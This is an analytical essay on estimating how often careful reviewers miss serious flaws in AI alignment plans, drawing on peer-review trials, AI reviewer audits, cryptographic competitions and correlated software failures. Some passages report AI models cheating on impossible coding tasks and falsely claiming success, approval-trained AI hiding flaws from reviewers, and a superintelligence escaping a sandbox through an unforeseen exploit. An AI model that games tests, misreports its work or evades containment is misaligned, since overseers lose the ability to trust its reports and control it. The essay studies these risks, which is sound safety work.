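Splitting an argument into stages can also mislead in the other direction. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes how the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which implied about a 2% chance overall. By late March Trump had passed four stages. The same reasoning would then have implied a 25% chance, while the probability on prediction markets was 75%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

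Silver multiplied correctly, and Trump may have looked like a long shot in advance. But the probability for each stage has to assume that Trump passed all the earlier ones, and a Trump who had won four stages was clearly a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind when he began. People find it hard to adjust enough for a success they have only imagined. Silver's list also assumed that Trump had to pass every stage, although he won enough delegates to avoid the contested convention at the end. And because people are reluctant to give a stage 95% or 99%, a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by adding stages.

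Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, finds the same mistakes in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger puts the chance that people build superintelligent agents at 90%, that ordinary training fails to align them at 30%, that better methods also fail at 30%, that no near miss leads humanity to shut them down at 40%, and that they can defeat humanity at 80%. The product is 2.6%, but raising each of the three middle figures to 50% would make it 9%.

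Bentham's Bulldog anticipated the charge that he had committed the fallacy. He said that each of his probabilities assumes the earlier failures, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all. Harms replied that saying this does not guarantee he adjusted enough. For example, suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, in which case each method fails 10% of the time, or hard, in which case each fails 50% of the time. Each method then has a 30% chance of failing overall. But if the first method fails, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that the second fails rises to 43%.

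Harms also points to routes that the five stages leave out, such as people deliberately using an obedient superintelligence to do something horrific. Bentham's Bulldog had given misuse a separate probability of 8%, about three times the 2.6%, so anyone who quotes the lower figure as his estimate of all AI risk is leaving out misuse.

Pessimists can misuse stages just as easily. Harms imagines someone who divides humanity's survival into a hundred separate years and gives each a modest-sounding 99% chance. Together, these imply a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone, even though the calculation uses no facts about superintelligence.

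The three-part split for the hidden flaw needs the same care, because the flaws that reviewers miss are not a random sample of all flaws. They may mostly be flaws that show up only in a very capable AI, when mistakes are hardest to undo, or small ones that later safeguards would catch. The 0.9 has to be the probability that a flaw reviewers miss leads to catastrophe, which could be higher or lower than the probability for flaws in general.

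## Measuring how often careful reviewers miss serious flaws

The calculation for the hidden flaw assumed a miss rate of 0.3, which nobody had measured. Miss rates are hard to measure because a clean review looks the same whether the reviewer missed a flaw or there was none to find. Researchers either plant errors in a document and count how many the reviewers report, or wait until someone finds out the truth about work that has already passed review. The miss rates they report for capable reviewers range from about 0.2 to 0.9, so an author could pick one to support almost any conclusion.

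### Errors planted in medical papers

In 1998 Fiona Godlee of the BMJ, a general medical journal, and two colleagues took a paper that the journal was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. Of the 221 who responded, the typical reviewer spotted two errors, 16% spotted none and nobody spotted more than five.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a longer trial with 607 BMJ reviewers. Over the course of the trial, the researchers sent every reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average, they found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers received training during the trial, either face to face or from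 a self-taught package, but the training made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of such training and likewise concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

These reviewers missed about seven in ten major errors. In the earlier table, a clean review at a miss rate of 0.7 lowered the chance of a serious flaw only from 50% to 41%, so a single clean review of this quality is weak evidence that there is no serious flaw.

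But an editor can reject a paper for one major error, and these papers had nine. If a reviewer had a 29% chance of spotting each one independently, the chance of missing all nine would be 0.71⁹, or about 5%. A reviewer from the experiment with eight errors later wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that they had called the paper unpublishable, listed three of its fatal flaws and offered to look for more. An experimenter counting errors would give that review three out of eight at most, although any editor who read it would have rejected the paper. For a plan with a single fatal flaw, the rate for individual errors is still the right one to use.

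Reviewers who liked the papers had also noticed fewer of their flaws. The error that reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, meaning that the experimenters did not really assign patients to treatments at random. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject. This matters to anyone relying on approval from a few experts, because those who approve are likely to have missed the most flaws.

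Reviewers seem to do no better with mistakes that authors make by accident. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. But a reporting deficiency is often just missing information, and a reviewer may notice one without thinking it worth mentioning.

### How AI reviewers compare

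Journals and authors now use language models as reviewers too. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They made three altered copies of each paper, each with at most four errors, and gave them to AI reviewers along with an unaltered copy to check for false alarms.

In astrophysics, the best system caught 70.6% of the errors. It was SKEPTHICAL, which the researchers built themselves and which looks up cited papers and runs code to check calculations. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best, catching 81.1%. These systems missed two or three errors in ten, while the BMJ reviewers missed seven. That does not make the systems better reviewers in general, because the BMJ errors were all flaws in method, while many of the errors in the newer tests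 were slips in a number or a formula.

Results also varied a lot with the kind of error. The table gives the best result that any system achieved on each kind:

| Kind of error | Example | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | An upper limit from a cited paper becomes a lower limit | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| Numbers | 14 galaxies in the body become 140 in the abstract | 91.1% | 91.1% |
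| Mathematics | A plus sign in a formula becomes a minus | 75.6% | 91.1% |
| General issues | The abstract contradicts the body | 82.2% | 84.4% |

The choice of model mattered even more. When asked in one sentence to referee the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. The gap was just as wide in machine learning. Instructions also made a large difference. Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs and download papers, found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors with the one-sentence request and 61.0% with detailed instructions, using the same model and tools. Given only the short request, it read each paper and replied without writing any scripts to check its contents. Because results vary so much with the model and instructions, a general figure for how much "AI reviewers" miss is not very useful.

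AI reviewers mostly found severe errors more often than subtle ones. Averaged over the systems that found a reasonable number of errors, detection of citation errors in machine learning rose from 21.5% for subtle errors to 51.9% for blatant ones. For general issues, however, the same systems found 71.1% of the subtle errors, 45.2% of the middle group and 80.7% of the blatant ones. The subtle errors included typos, which are easy to see and do no harm. The middle group included invented evidence, such as a remark about "preliminary checks" that appear nowhere else in the paper. A plan that relies on checks nobody ran could fail completely, yet the AI reviewers found this kind of error harder to catch than typos.

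A reviewer could also get a low miss rate by flagging everything. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on unaltered papers were clearly false, but across the leading systems, 30% of the flags about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A human still has to sort through the flags, and someone who has learned to expect false alarms may dismiss a correct one.

Language models did most of the scoring in this study. One researcher scored the results for one paper by hand, without seeing the models' scores, and agreed with them in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the models had counted an error as found by a reviewer and the researcher had not, so the detection rates may be slightly too high.

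Many of these planted errors would not invalidate a paper. For *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues had language models rewrite passages in papers so that a key claim no longer held, and filtered out trivial edits. This left 713 papers with one such error each. They then asked five models to list the passages most likely to contain a serious error. The best, GPT-5, included the right passage in its top ten guesses 39.1% of the time and in its top three 19.2% of the time. Zubeldia and colleagues tested newer models on different errors, so the gap between the two sets of results reflects both progress in AI and the difficulty of the task.

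### How many flawed papers get through

The miss rate differs from the share of approved work that is flawed. To estimate that share, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker based on GPT-5 over 2,500 published papers from two leading AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, most of them minor, and at least one potentially substantive mistake in 23.8% of the ICLR papers, 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 36.0% of the TMLR papers. Human researchers checked 316 of the flags and confirmed 263. In a separate test, the checker found only 60% of 90 planted errors, so the papers may well contain more mistakes than it flagged.

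These percentages correspond to the 30 ÷ 130 in the earlier example, the probability of a flaw given a clean review. But "potentially substantive" is a much lower bar than "serious". One paper with a confirmed mistake in this class described a dataset as about 100 times larger than it was. That could mislead a reader, but the paper's method might work just as well.

Published corrections give a lower figure. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* looked at 127 articles on medical trials and found that 24 had a correction. Only six of the 38 corrected errors were major, meaning they affected the study's conclusions, so at most 5% of the articles had a major error that the journal had corrected. Ord and colleagues used an estimate from retractions that was lower still, between 0.1% and 1%.

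The share of reviewed papers with a "serious" flaw can be under 1% or over 30%, depending on whether you count retractions, major corrections or anything an AI checker flags as potentially important. Retractions and corrections undercount flaws because journals act only on errors that someone noticed and reported, while an AI checker may overcount them by calling a mistake substantive when the paper's conclusion would still hold.

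### Ciphers that experts tried to break

Journal reviewers gain little by finding an error, but a cryptographer can build a reputation by breaking a well-known cipher, so ciphers are a better guide to what happens when skilled people really want to break a design.

In 2017 the US standards agency NIST posted 69 designs for encryption and digital signatures that were meant to resist quantum computers, and cryptographers began attacking them. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, lists what happened to each one. He counts a design as broken if someone has publicly shown that its smallest proposed version is easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher. He treats a design as unbroken if the evidence is unclear.

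Attackers broke 21 of the 69 designs during the first round, which ended in January 2019. By December 2023 they had broken 12 of the other 48. They had therefore missed flaws in 12 of the 33 designs now known to be broken, or 36%, after a little over a year of public attack. Bernstein warns that the real failure rates could be much higher, since some of the 36 unbroken designs may have undiscovered weaknesses.

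NIST chose 28 of the 48 unbroken designs for the second round. Attackers later broke 10 of those 28, but only 2 of the 20 that NIST had left out. Cryptographers had more reason to attack the designs still in the competition, and some of the rejected ones may have survived only because people lost interest in them, so the difference doesn't show that NIST chose badly. NIST was also selecting designs for further study, not giving them final approval.

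Some of the breaks were total. One attack broke Rainbow, a signature system, in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop. SIKE, an encryption system, had survived more than four years of public scrutiny when NIST kept it in the competition for a fourth round. A few weeks later, researchers published an attack that broke one version in about ten minutes on a single processor core. The break of EMBLEM was much milder. Bernstein estimates that the system fell short of its security target by a factor of about 128, so an attack is still far beyond any real computer. All three count equally towards the 33, so even here "broken" covers both disasters and technical failures.

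### What a machine-checked proof rules out

In mathematics, a reviewer's judgement is sometimes unnecessary. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an AI model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also corrected 14 manuscripts within 24 hours, as the French site Actu Alt Plus reported in *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026).

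Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but this counts only manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew within a day because someone had found an error. The three also reflect a single error that spread to all of them. A flipped sign can be among the hardest mistakes in a paper to notice and still invalidate every result that depends on it.

A proof assistant such as Lean can prevent this kind of mistake. It is a program that checks each inference in a proof written in a formal language. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms the author wrote down, and the reasoning contains no sign errors.

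The theorem may still not express what its author meant. Suppose a programmer proves that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order, but forgets to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy this theorem, so even a valid proof wouldn't show that the program sorts its input.

A machine-checked proof about an alignment plan would usefully remove errors of deduction. But someone would still have to write down in formal language how the AI should behave, and show that the mathematical model in the proof matches the AI that the developers built. Either step could easily contain a serious flaw, and ordinary reviewers would have to look for it.

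### Choosing a reference class

Statisticians call the group of past cases from which you borrow a rate a reference class. Here are the main candidates, with the detection figures converted into miss rates:

| Reviewers | Flaws | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| BMJ reviewers (Schroter and colleagues) | Planted major errors of method | 0.67 to 0.71 |
| Best AI reviewer in each field (Zubeldia and colleagues) | Planted errors, from typos to contradictions | 0.19 to 0.29 |
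| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a one-sentence request (Zubeldia and colleagues) | The same errors | 0.88 to 0.89 |
| GPT-5 with ten guesses (Xi and colleagues) | Planted errors that invalidate a key claim | 0.61 |
| Public attackers in the first round (Bernstein) | Weaknesses known by December 2023 | At least 0.36 |

The advantage of planting errors is that the experimenter knows how many there are. Researchers can count natural errors only if someone eventually finds them, so miss rates based on natural errors tend to be too low.

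On the other hand, planted errors may be unusually easy to find, because whoever plants one usually edits a single passage of a finished paper and leaves the rest alone. If the abstract mentions 140 galaxies and the body mentions 14, a careful reader can see that something is wrong without knowing any astronomy. An author who believes something false will have written the whole paper to fit it, so there may be no such inconsistency to notice.

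Review time also matters. SKEPTHICAL took about 24 minutes per paper, and the single models took one or two. A journal reviewer may spend a few hours. In the LessWrong story, some of the best-known people in the field study the plan for a very long time. None of these trials compared short reviews with long ones, so they don't show how quickly the miss rate falls with extra effort. The history of the NIST designs suggests that a year can be too short to find a serious flaw, even when many experts are trying.

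The chance that every reviewer misses a flaw also depends on how many reviewers there are. If three people each miss 70% of serious flaws and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss a given flaw about 34% of the time (0.7³). With ten people, this falls to 3%. Real reviewers often have the same training and rely on the same tests, so these figures are a best case.

Suppose a small team at a lab will read an alignment plan for a few weeks before the lab acts on it. No row in the table fits this case well, so it seems more honest to give a range of 0.3 to 0.8 for the miss rate than a single figure. If the chance of a serious flaw was 50% before the review, a clean review would lower it to between 23% and 44%. If the author's conclusion holds at both ends of that range, there is no need to argue about the exact miss rate. If it holds only at 0.8, the author should explain why this team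 would do worse than most of the reviewers in the table.

### Why alignment plans might be different

None of these figures comes from reviews of alignment plans. Nobody has a collection of plans for aligning a superintelligence and a record of which ones worked, so there is nothing to score reviewers against. A lab could get somewhat closer to such a measurement by planting flaws in its own plans, but only flaws that someone at the lab already understood.

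Also, a reviewer could find the planted errors by reading the paper, looking up a source or redoing a calculation, and cryptographers can often confirm an attack by running it. The fatal flaw in an alignment plan may be a false assumption about how an AI will behave once it is far more capable than any existing one. If only an experiment could expose that assumption, a reviewer could miss it however carefully they read the plan. Zubeldia and colleagues left out questions such as whether a paper's experiments were adequate or lacked a necessary control, because these rarely have a clear right answer. An alignment reviewer would spend much of their time on such questions, so the miss rate could be considerably higher than 0.3.

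The LessWrong poster's assumption that the miss rate is 1 is a much stronger claim. The 263 confirmed mistakes in the AI papers had all got past the authors and reviewers, but human researchers could see that they were mistakes once the checker pointed them out. People can often recognise a flaw they would never have found themselves, so experts with good tools might catch a flaw that every unaided expert misses. Assuming that they would still miss it requires a separate argument.

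The figures also don't measure how many alignment plans have a serious flaw. The BMJ trials show at most that a clean review is weak evidence of safety, which isn't enough to show that alignment is hard.

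## Adjusting for work selected to pass review and for shared blind spots

Once AI systems write most alignment research, reviewers may miss more errors than they did in the trials that planted errors in medical papers. The strongest reason to expect this is that developers train these systems partly on whether people approve of their output, which could select for errors that reviewers don't notice. If the experimenters had kept rewriting each planted error until reviewers stopped noticing it, the miss rate would have been close to 1. The other main reason is that several reviewers may overlook the same error, in which case ten clean reviews would be little better evidence than one.

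### Repairing a flaw or hiding it

In the earlier example, 100 of 200 plans had a serious flaw, and reviewers with a miss rate of 0.3 caught 70 of them. We assumed that nobody used those 70. In practice, authors usually revise a rejected plan and submit it again.

Suppose the authors repair all 70 flaws the reviewers caught. Every plan eventually passes, and only the 30 missed flaws remain, so 15% of the approved plans are flawed. Now suppose the authors change each of the 70 plans only until the reviewers no longer see the problem. All 200 plans still pass, but 100 of them are flawed, as many as before the review. The reviewers are equally skilled in both cases, so the difference comes from whether the authors found it easier to repair a flaw or to hide it.

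Authors can hide a flaw without meaning to, for example by rewording a passage that a reviewer found unconvincing. Training an AI on human approval can hide flaws on a large scale. People score the AI's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the AI to produce answers that score higher. If the scorers cannot tell a sound argument from a subtly broken one, the training will favour whichever reads better.

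The pressure on an AI to produce work that passes review depends on how developers train it. *A minimal viable product for alignment* is Leike's proposal to build AI systems that help with alignment research. In a 2022 LessWrong discussion of the proposal, one participant pointed out that an AI that only imitates existing research would not be under this pressure. It would copy human researchers' mistakes, and reviewers should miss those about as often as they do now.

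### Four reasons to expect worse from AI-written research

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research and each generation helps to show that the next is safe. They assume that the agents are not secretly sabotaging the work, but still think the plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong. They give four reasons why reviewers may find errors harder to catch in AI research than in human research.

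1. Training on approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.
2. AI agents make mistakes that do not resemble human ones. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the AI under test what the test is for.
3. Some solutions may rely on arguments that no human can follow.
4. Agents that share training data, training methods or even the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) may repeat each other's errors.

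There is some evidence of the pressure behind the first reason. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which developers gave AI models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The tests show that models sometimes fake success when they cannot achieve it. They don't measure how often models get away with it, because the figures include only the cases that developers detected.

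The second reason could raise or lower the miss rate, since an unfamiliar mistake may be easy to overlook or may stand out. The third leads to a miss only if reviewers approve an argument they cannot follow. They could refuse, although a company in a hurry might not let them. The first and fourth therefore seem the most useful for estimating a miss rate, and researchers could test both on existing systems.

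All four reasons apply mainly to what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding what an experiment on a weak AI implies about a much stronger one is such a task, whereas checking a mathematical proof is not.

### Research that experiments or proofs can check

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is more hopeful because evaluating much alignment research does not depend on a reader's opinion alone. Some of this research aims to improve a measurement, such as how often a model cheats on its tests. Some resembles ordinary science, in which researchers argue about what a result means but can run another experiment to find out. The rest is conceptual research, which, like philosophy, people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith thinks humanity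 has a fairly strong record of judging ordinary science and a weak one of judging conceptual work.

He would therefore automate the testable research first. Suppose an AI proposes a way to detect lies in other AIs. Researchers can train a model to lie about certain facts and see whether the method catches the lies. If it doesn't, a persuasive write-up won't help. The automated researchers could then run many experiments on ways to judge conceptual work, such as having two AIs debate a claim in front of a human.

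Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. If a colleague has always reported her failed experiments, her record gives you a reason to trust her next paper, apart from what the paper contains. We have less evidence of this kind about AI systems, although researchers can collect some by studying the systems' behaviour and internal workings.

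The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many experimental results into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues think much of the danger lies in that step. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building AIs as good as the best human alignment researchers will not require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If he is right, humans might do most of the remaining conceptual work themselves; otherwise, they would have to rely on AI for the kind of research they are worst at judging.

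### Is checking easier than producing?

People who want to delegate alignment research to AI often argue that checking work is easier than doing it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike points out that choosing a smartphone is much easier than building one. Paul Christiano applied the idea to research and development in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), writing that "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

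In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argues that this is badly wrong. He predicts that if he picked a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find it bad in ways he had never noticed but would gladly have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't notice such faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. For the same reason, he expects hidden faults in the alignment research that AI systems do for us.

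Wentworth did not carry out this survey. He told a commenter that the idea is very testable but costly to test. Another commenter said they had mostly had the opposite experience, researching popular products and discovering clever features.

In the discussion below the post, Wentworth described work that is hard to check even afterwards. Suppose 100 people each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is faulty, and you are responsible for a backup connector. If the product fails at launch, you still can't tell whether your connector was to blame. He also mentioned a medical paper about a protein's role in inflammation, which doesn't give readers enough information to tell whether its result is right, and a contractor's code, which may have security holes. A formal proof could rule out some of these holes, but writing down exactly what the code should do may take as much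 work as writing the code.

Further work would help more in some of these examples than in others. Another laboratory could repeat the medical experiment, and engineers could take the failed product apart, at some expense. The medical paper is hard to judge from its text alone, but Carlsmith would count its result as testable.

Christiano did not reply to the post, but a commenter who shares much of his view said that it attacks the wrong claim. Wentworth had argued that checking is not easy, whereas the claim at issue is that checking is easier than producing. By that standard, a refrigerator with hidden faults is a counterexample only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing the faults. Another commenter gave the example of being able to tell that a pepper grinder grinds pepper while having no idea how to make one.

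Both sides can be right, because a reviewer might need only a week to check a plan that took three years to write and still miss 70% of its serious flaws. Christiano's comparison matters when deciding whether to do the research ourselves or delegate it. But to decide how much a clean review should reassure us, we need the miss rate, which we can't infer from reviewing being easier than producing. We can't infer it from household goods either, because nobody inspects them as thoroughly as a lab should inspect an alignment plan.

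What the reviewer has to check also matters. Once someone reports a security hole, other people can usually confirm it quickly, but confirming that there are none is far harder. A similar difference came up in the 2022 discussion, where Christiano wrote that recognising a good cipher, or a working attack on one, is easier than inventing it. Another participant replied by citing AES, the standard cipher, and guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had spent learning to recognise a good cipher. Cryptographers still can't prove that AES is secure.

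Wentworth later argued more narrowly that if our survival depends on even one property of an AI that we cannot check, we cannot safely delegate the work of ensuring that property. His candidates included strategic deception. A commenter replied that some forms of deception are detectable, and that catching the simpler ones would teach developers which training methods produce deception.

### Counting the proposals that look good

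In the 2022 discussion, Wentworth also offered a more mathematical argument about the set of all possible ten-page documents. Some of them would look like good alignment proposals to a human evaluator, and some of those would actually be good. In such a huge set, each additional complicated condition shrinks the number of documents exponentially, so only a tiny fraction of the proposals that look good should actually be good.

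Another participant illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose 2^200 possible texts look promising to a reviewer and 2^100 of them would produce an aligned AI. A promising text picked at random would have a 1 in 2^100 chance of working, or about 1 in 10^30.

Christiano objected that the same count applies when the author is human. Almost all the persuasive documents a person could write are also bad, but we can infer little from this about the ones people do write. He also found it suspicious that the argument's conclusion is the same for any reviewer who is less than nearly perfect, since the reviewer's skill obviously matters. Wentworth replied that human authors can observe their own thinking and so have reasons to trust the process as well as the result. An AI may think so differently from humans that it could more easily fake a line of reasoning they can follow than actually use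 one.

Christiano's objection seems right to me as a matter of probability, because nobody picks documents at random. Billions of ten-digit numbers look like a friend's phone number and only one of them is right, but if you ask your friend for the number, you will almost certainly get the right one. Wentworth's reply is a better argument than the count because it is about how proposals are produced. The LessWrong poster's guess of dozens of fake solutions for every true one has the same problem as the count, since it needs to be about the proposals researchers actually come up with.

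Christiano thought that if the evaluation is short, hiding flaws from the evaluator is obviously easier than doing good work. He guessed that good work rapidly becomes easier as evaluations get longer and well-informed critics point out holes, though how rapidly depends on the field.

### When reviewers share a blind spot

A lab that doubts one reviewer can ask for more. Suppose again that a plan has a 50% chance of a serious flaw, that each reviewer misses 70% of such flaws, and that reviewers always pass sound plans. If three reviewers' misses are unrelated, three clean reviews lower the chance of a flaw to

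0.7³ ÷ (1 + 0.7³) ≈ 0.26.

If the three reviews always miss the same flaws, the second and third add nothing, and the chance stays at 0.41, as after a single review.

Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that half of all serious flaws are in a blind spot that every reviewer shares, and that each reviewer independently misses 40% of the others. Each still misses 70% overall. The table gives the chance of a serious flaw after all the reviews come back clean:

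| Clean reviews | Unrelated misses | Half the flaws in a shared blind spot | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

If reviewers share a blind spot, adding more of them can't bring the chance that approved work is flawed below one in three. After three such reviewers, a fourth with the same 70% miss rate but unrelated blind spots would lower it to about 27%.

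Safety papers can share blind spots too. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI is safe but all rely on the same theory of why AI systems behave as they do. Suppose each paper reports a test that a safe AI always passes and a dangerous one passes half the time. Starting from even odds, ten independent passes leave about a 0.1% chance that the AI is dangerous. If there is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a dangerous AI would pass every test, the chance that the AI is dangerous becomes about 9%, even if every paper reports its results correctly.

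### Programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable programs by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority result. The method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do.

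Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor in a simple anti-missile system. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted into the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

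The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and the other four were right more than 99% of the time. Yet on some tests, eight programs failed together. If failures were independent, the chance of this happening at least once in a million tests would be less than one in ten billion, even if every program that failed had done so as often as these figures allow.

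When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar. People who never speak to each other can still make mistakes in the same places because those places are difficult, so a lab can't remove this kind of correlation just by keeping its reviewers apart.

Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites Hatton's partial replication on a different problem, which also found that failures were not independent. Hatton later showed that using several versions can still make a system more reliable, though by less than if their failures were independent.

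### Do AI reviewers make the same mistakes?

AI reviewers from different companies could catch errors that human reviewers miss, but they may share blind spots of their own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Two models did this more often if they had the same developer or base architecture, and also if both were accurate. Part of the effect of accuracy may be harmless, since some wrong answers are nearly right and any good model might pick them. But it could also mean that as AI reviewers improve, each one catches more errors while adding a second reviewer helps less.

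*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between each pair of models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, and describes the three models as in effect a single oracle with noise.

That comparison may exaggerate how much the models share a blind spot, because unpredictable events make forecasters' errors correlate even if nobody has overlooked anything. Two forecasters who sensibly give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads will have perfectly correlated errors, since both are too low when the coin lands heads and too high when it lands tails. The human range also comes from earlier research, so it may reflect easier or harder questions.

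Neither study measured how often one AI reviewer misses a serious flaw in an alignment plan when another has already missed it, which is what a lab most needs to know. Two reviewers can write different-looking reports and still miss the same flaws. For computer code, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures how differently two programs are written and, separately, whether they fail on the same inputs.

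### What "experts are fallible" adds

The miss rate of about 0.7 in the BMJ trials already reflects the reviewers' fallibility. Someone who raises it to 0.9 because "even experts make mistakes" counts that fallibility twice. To justify a higher figure, they would have to name something that makes this review worse than the measured ones. For example, developers may have trained the AI author on approval from these same reviewers, or every reviewer may have relied on the same test for deception.

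A named mechanism also suggests an experiment. Researchers could plant flaws in an AI's early drafts, train the AI to win the reviewers' approval, and see whether the reviewers then miss a larger share of the flaws that remain. If the miss rate hardly changes, the mechanism may be real but too weak to matter. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which an AI hides errors in a collection of research papers and a second team tries to find them with AI help.

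In the story of the fake alignment solution, nobody optimized the plan to impress Yudkowsky and Wentworth, so the argument from selection is weak. A shared blind spot is more plausible, since the two know each other's work and share many concerns. The poster could have pointed to an assumption they both make, and readers could then have looked for a reviewer who rejects it.

Optimists also need a mechanism to justify lowering the estimated miss rate. For example, reviewers may have AI assistants that find different flaws, and a lab can test whether they do. Expecting experts to be careful justifies a lower estimate only if they will be more careful than the reviewers in the trials.

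Even if selection or shared blind spots make a review useless, the chance of a flaw only stays where it was before the review. A clean review raises that chance only if reviewers pass flawed plans more often than sound ones, which might happen if training makes flawed plans more persuasive. Otherwise, anyone who thinks a flaw is 90% likely needs a reason unrelated to the reviewers.

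## Testing the claim that a superintelligence will find an exploit

In the sandbox story, the AI looks for the flaw, so the miss rates of human reviewers are of little use. The engineers could do everything right by human standards, and a superintelligence might still get out by a route they did not think of. To test whether it would, we need evidence about which exploits exist and how much intelligence helps find them.

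### Expecting a win without predicting the moves

Arbital explains the basic idea with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making the same moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict the moves, but can still be confident that Deep Blue will win. Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we can't hold all of its options in our minds.

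A person could expect Deep Blue to win a chess game without being able to predict its moves. Similarly, a superintelligence might find a way to escape even if nobody can say exactly how, so the common objection that nobody can describe the escape is not a good reason to feel reassured.

But a bet on Deep Blue depends on the game as well as the player. Chess leaves plenty of room for skill, and both sides start with the same pieces. In Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, Yudkowsky says the key premise is that the problem is rich. A problem is rich if more computing power keeps yielding better solutions.

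Tic-tac-toe is not rich, since even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy. Some very hard problems are not rich either. Yudkowsky describes one whose only good solution is like an inaccessible peak surrounded by perfectly flat ground. Guessing a long random password is similar, because you can't tell from a wrong guess how close it was. Yudkowsky writes that an advanced agent might not do relevantly better than a human on such a problem.

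He adds that the limit in tic-tac-toe applies only to what happens on the board. An AI that could affect the outside world, which is a very rich domain, might offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. He thinks human psychology is also a very rich domain.

The strongest version of the claim is that a superintelligence will find strategies we wouldn't recognise even if we saw them, just as someone in the 11th century wouldn't recognise an air conditioner. The example shows that such strategies can exist. It is weaker evidence that intelligence alone can find them, because people discovered the physics behind air conditioning through centuries of experiments. A medieval genius probably could not have worked it out from books. An AI in a sandbox may know all of today's science, but it could still need experiments to discover new facts.

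Surprising behaviour is also weak evidence of superior ability. Arbital points out that an AI can surprise us even if it is less competent than we are, because it searches options that humans rarely consider.

### Four questions about an exploit

Anyone who claims that a superintelligence will find an exploit and cause a disaster with it has to answer yes to four questions:

1. Does an exploit exist?
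2. Can the AI find it with the time and data available?
3. Can the AI reach it? It may know of a flaw in a machine to which it has no connection.
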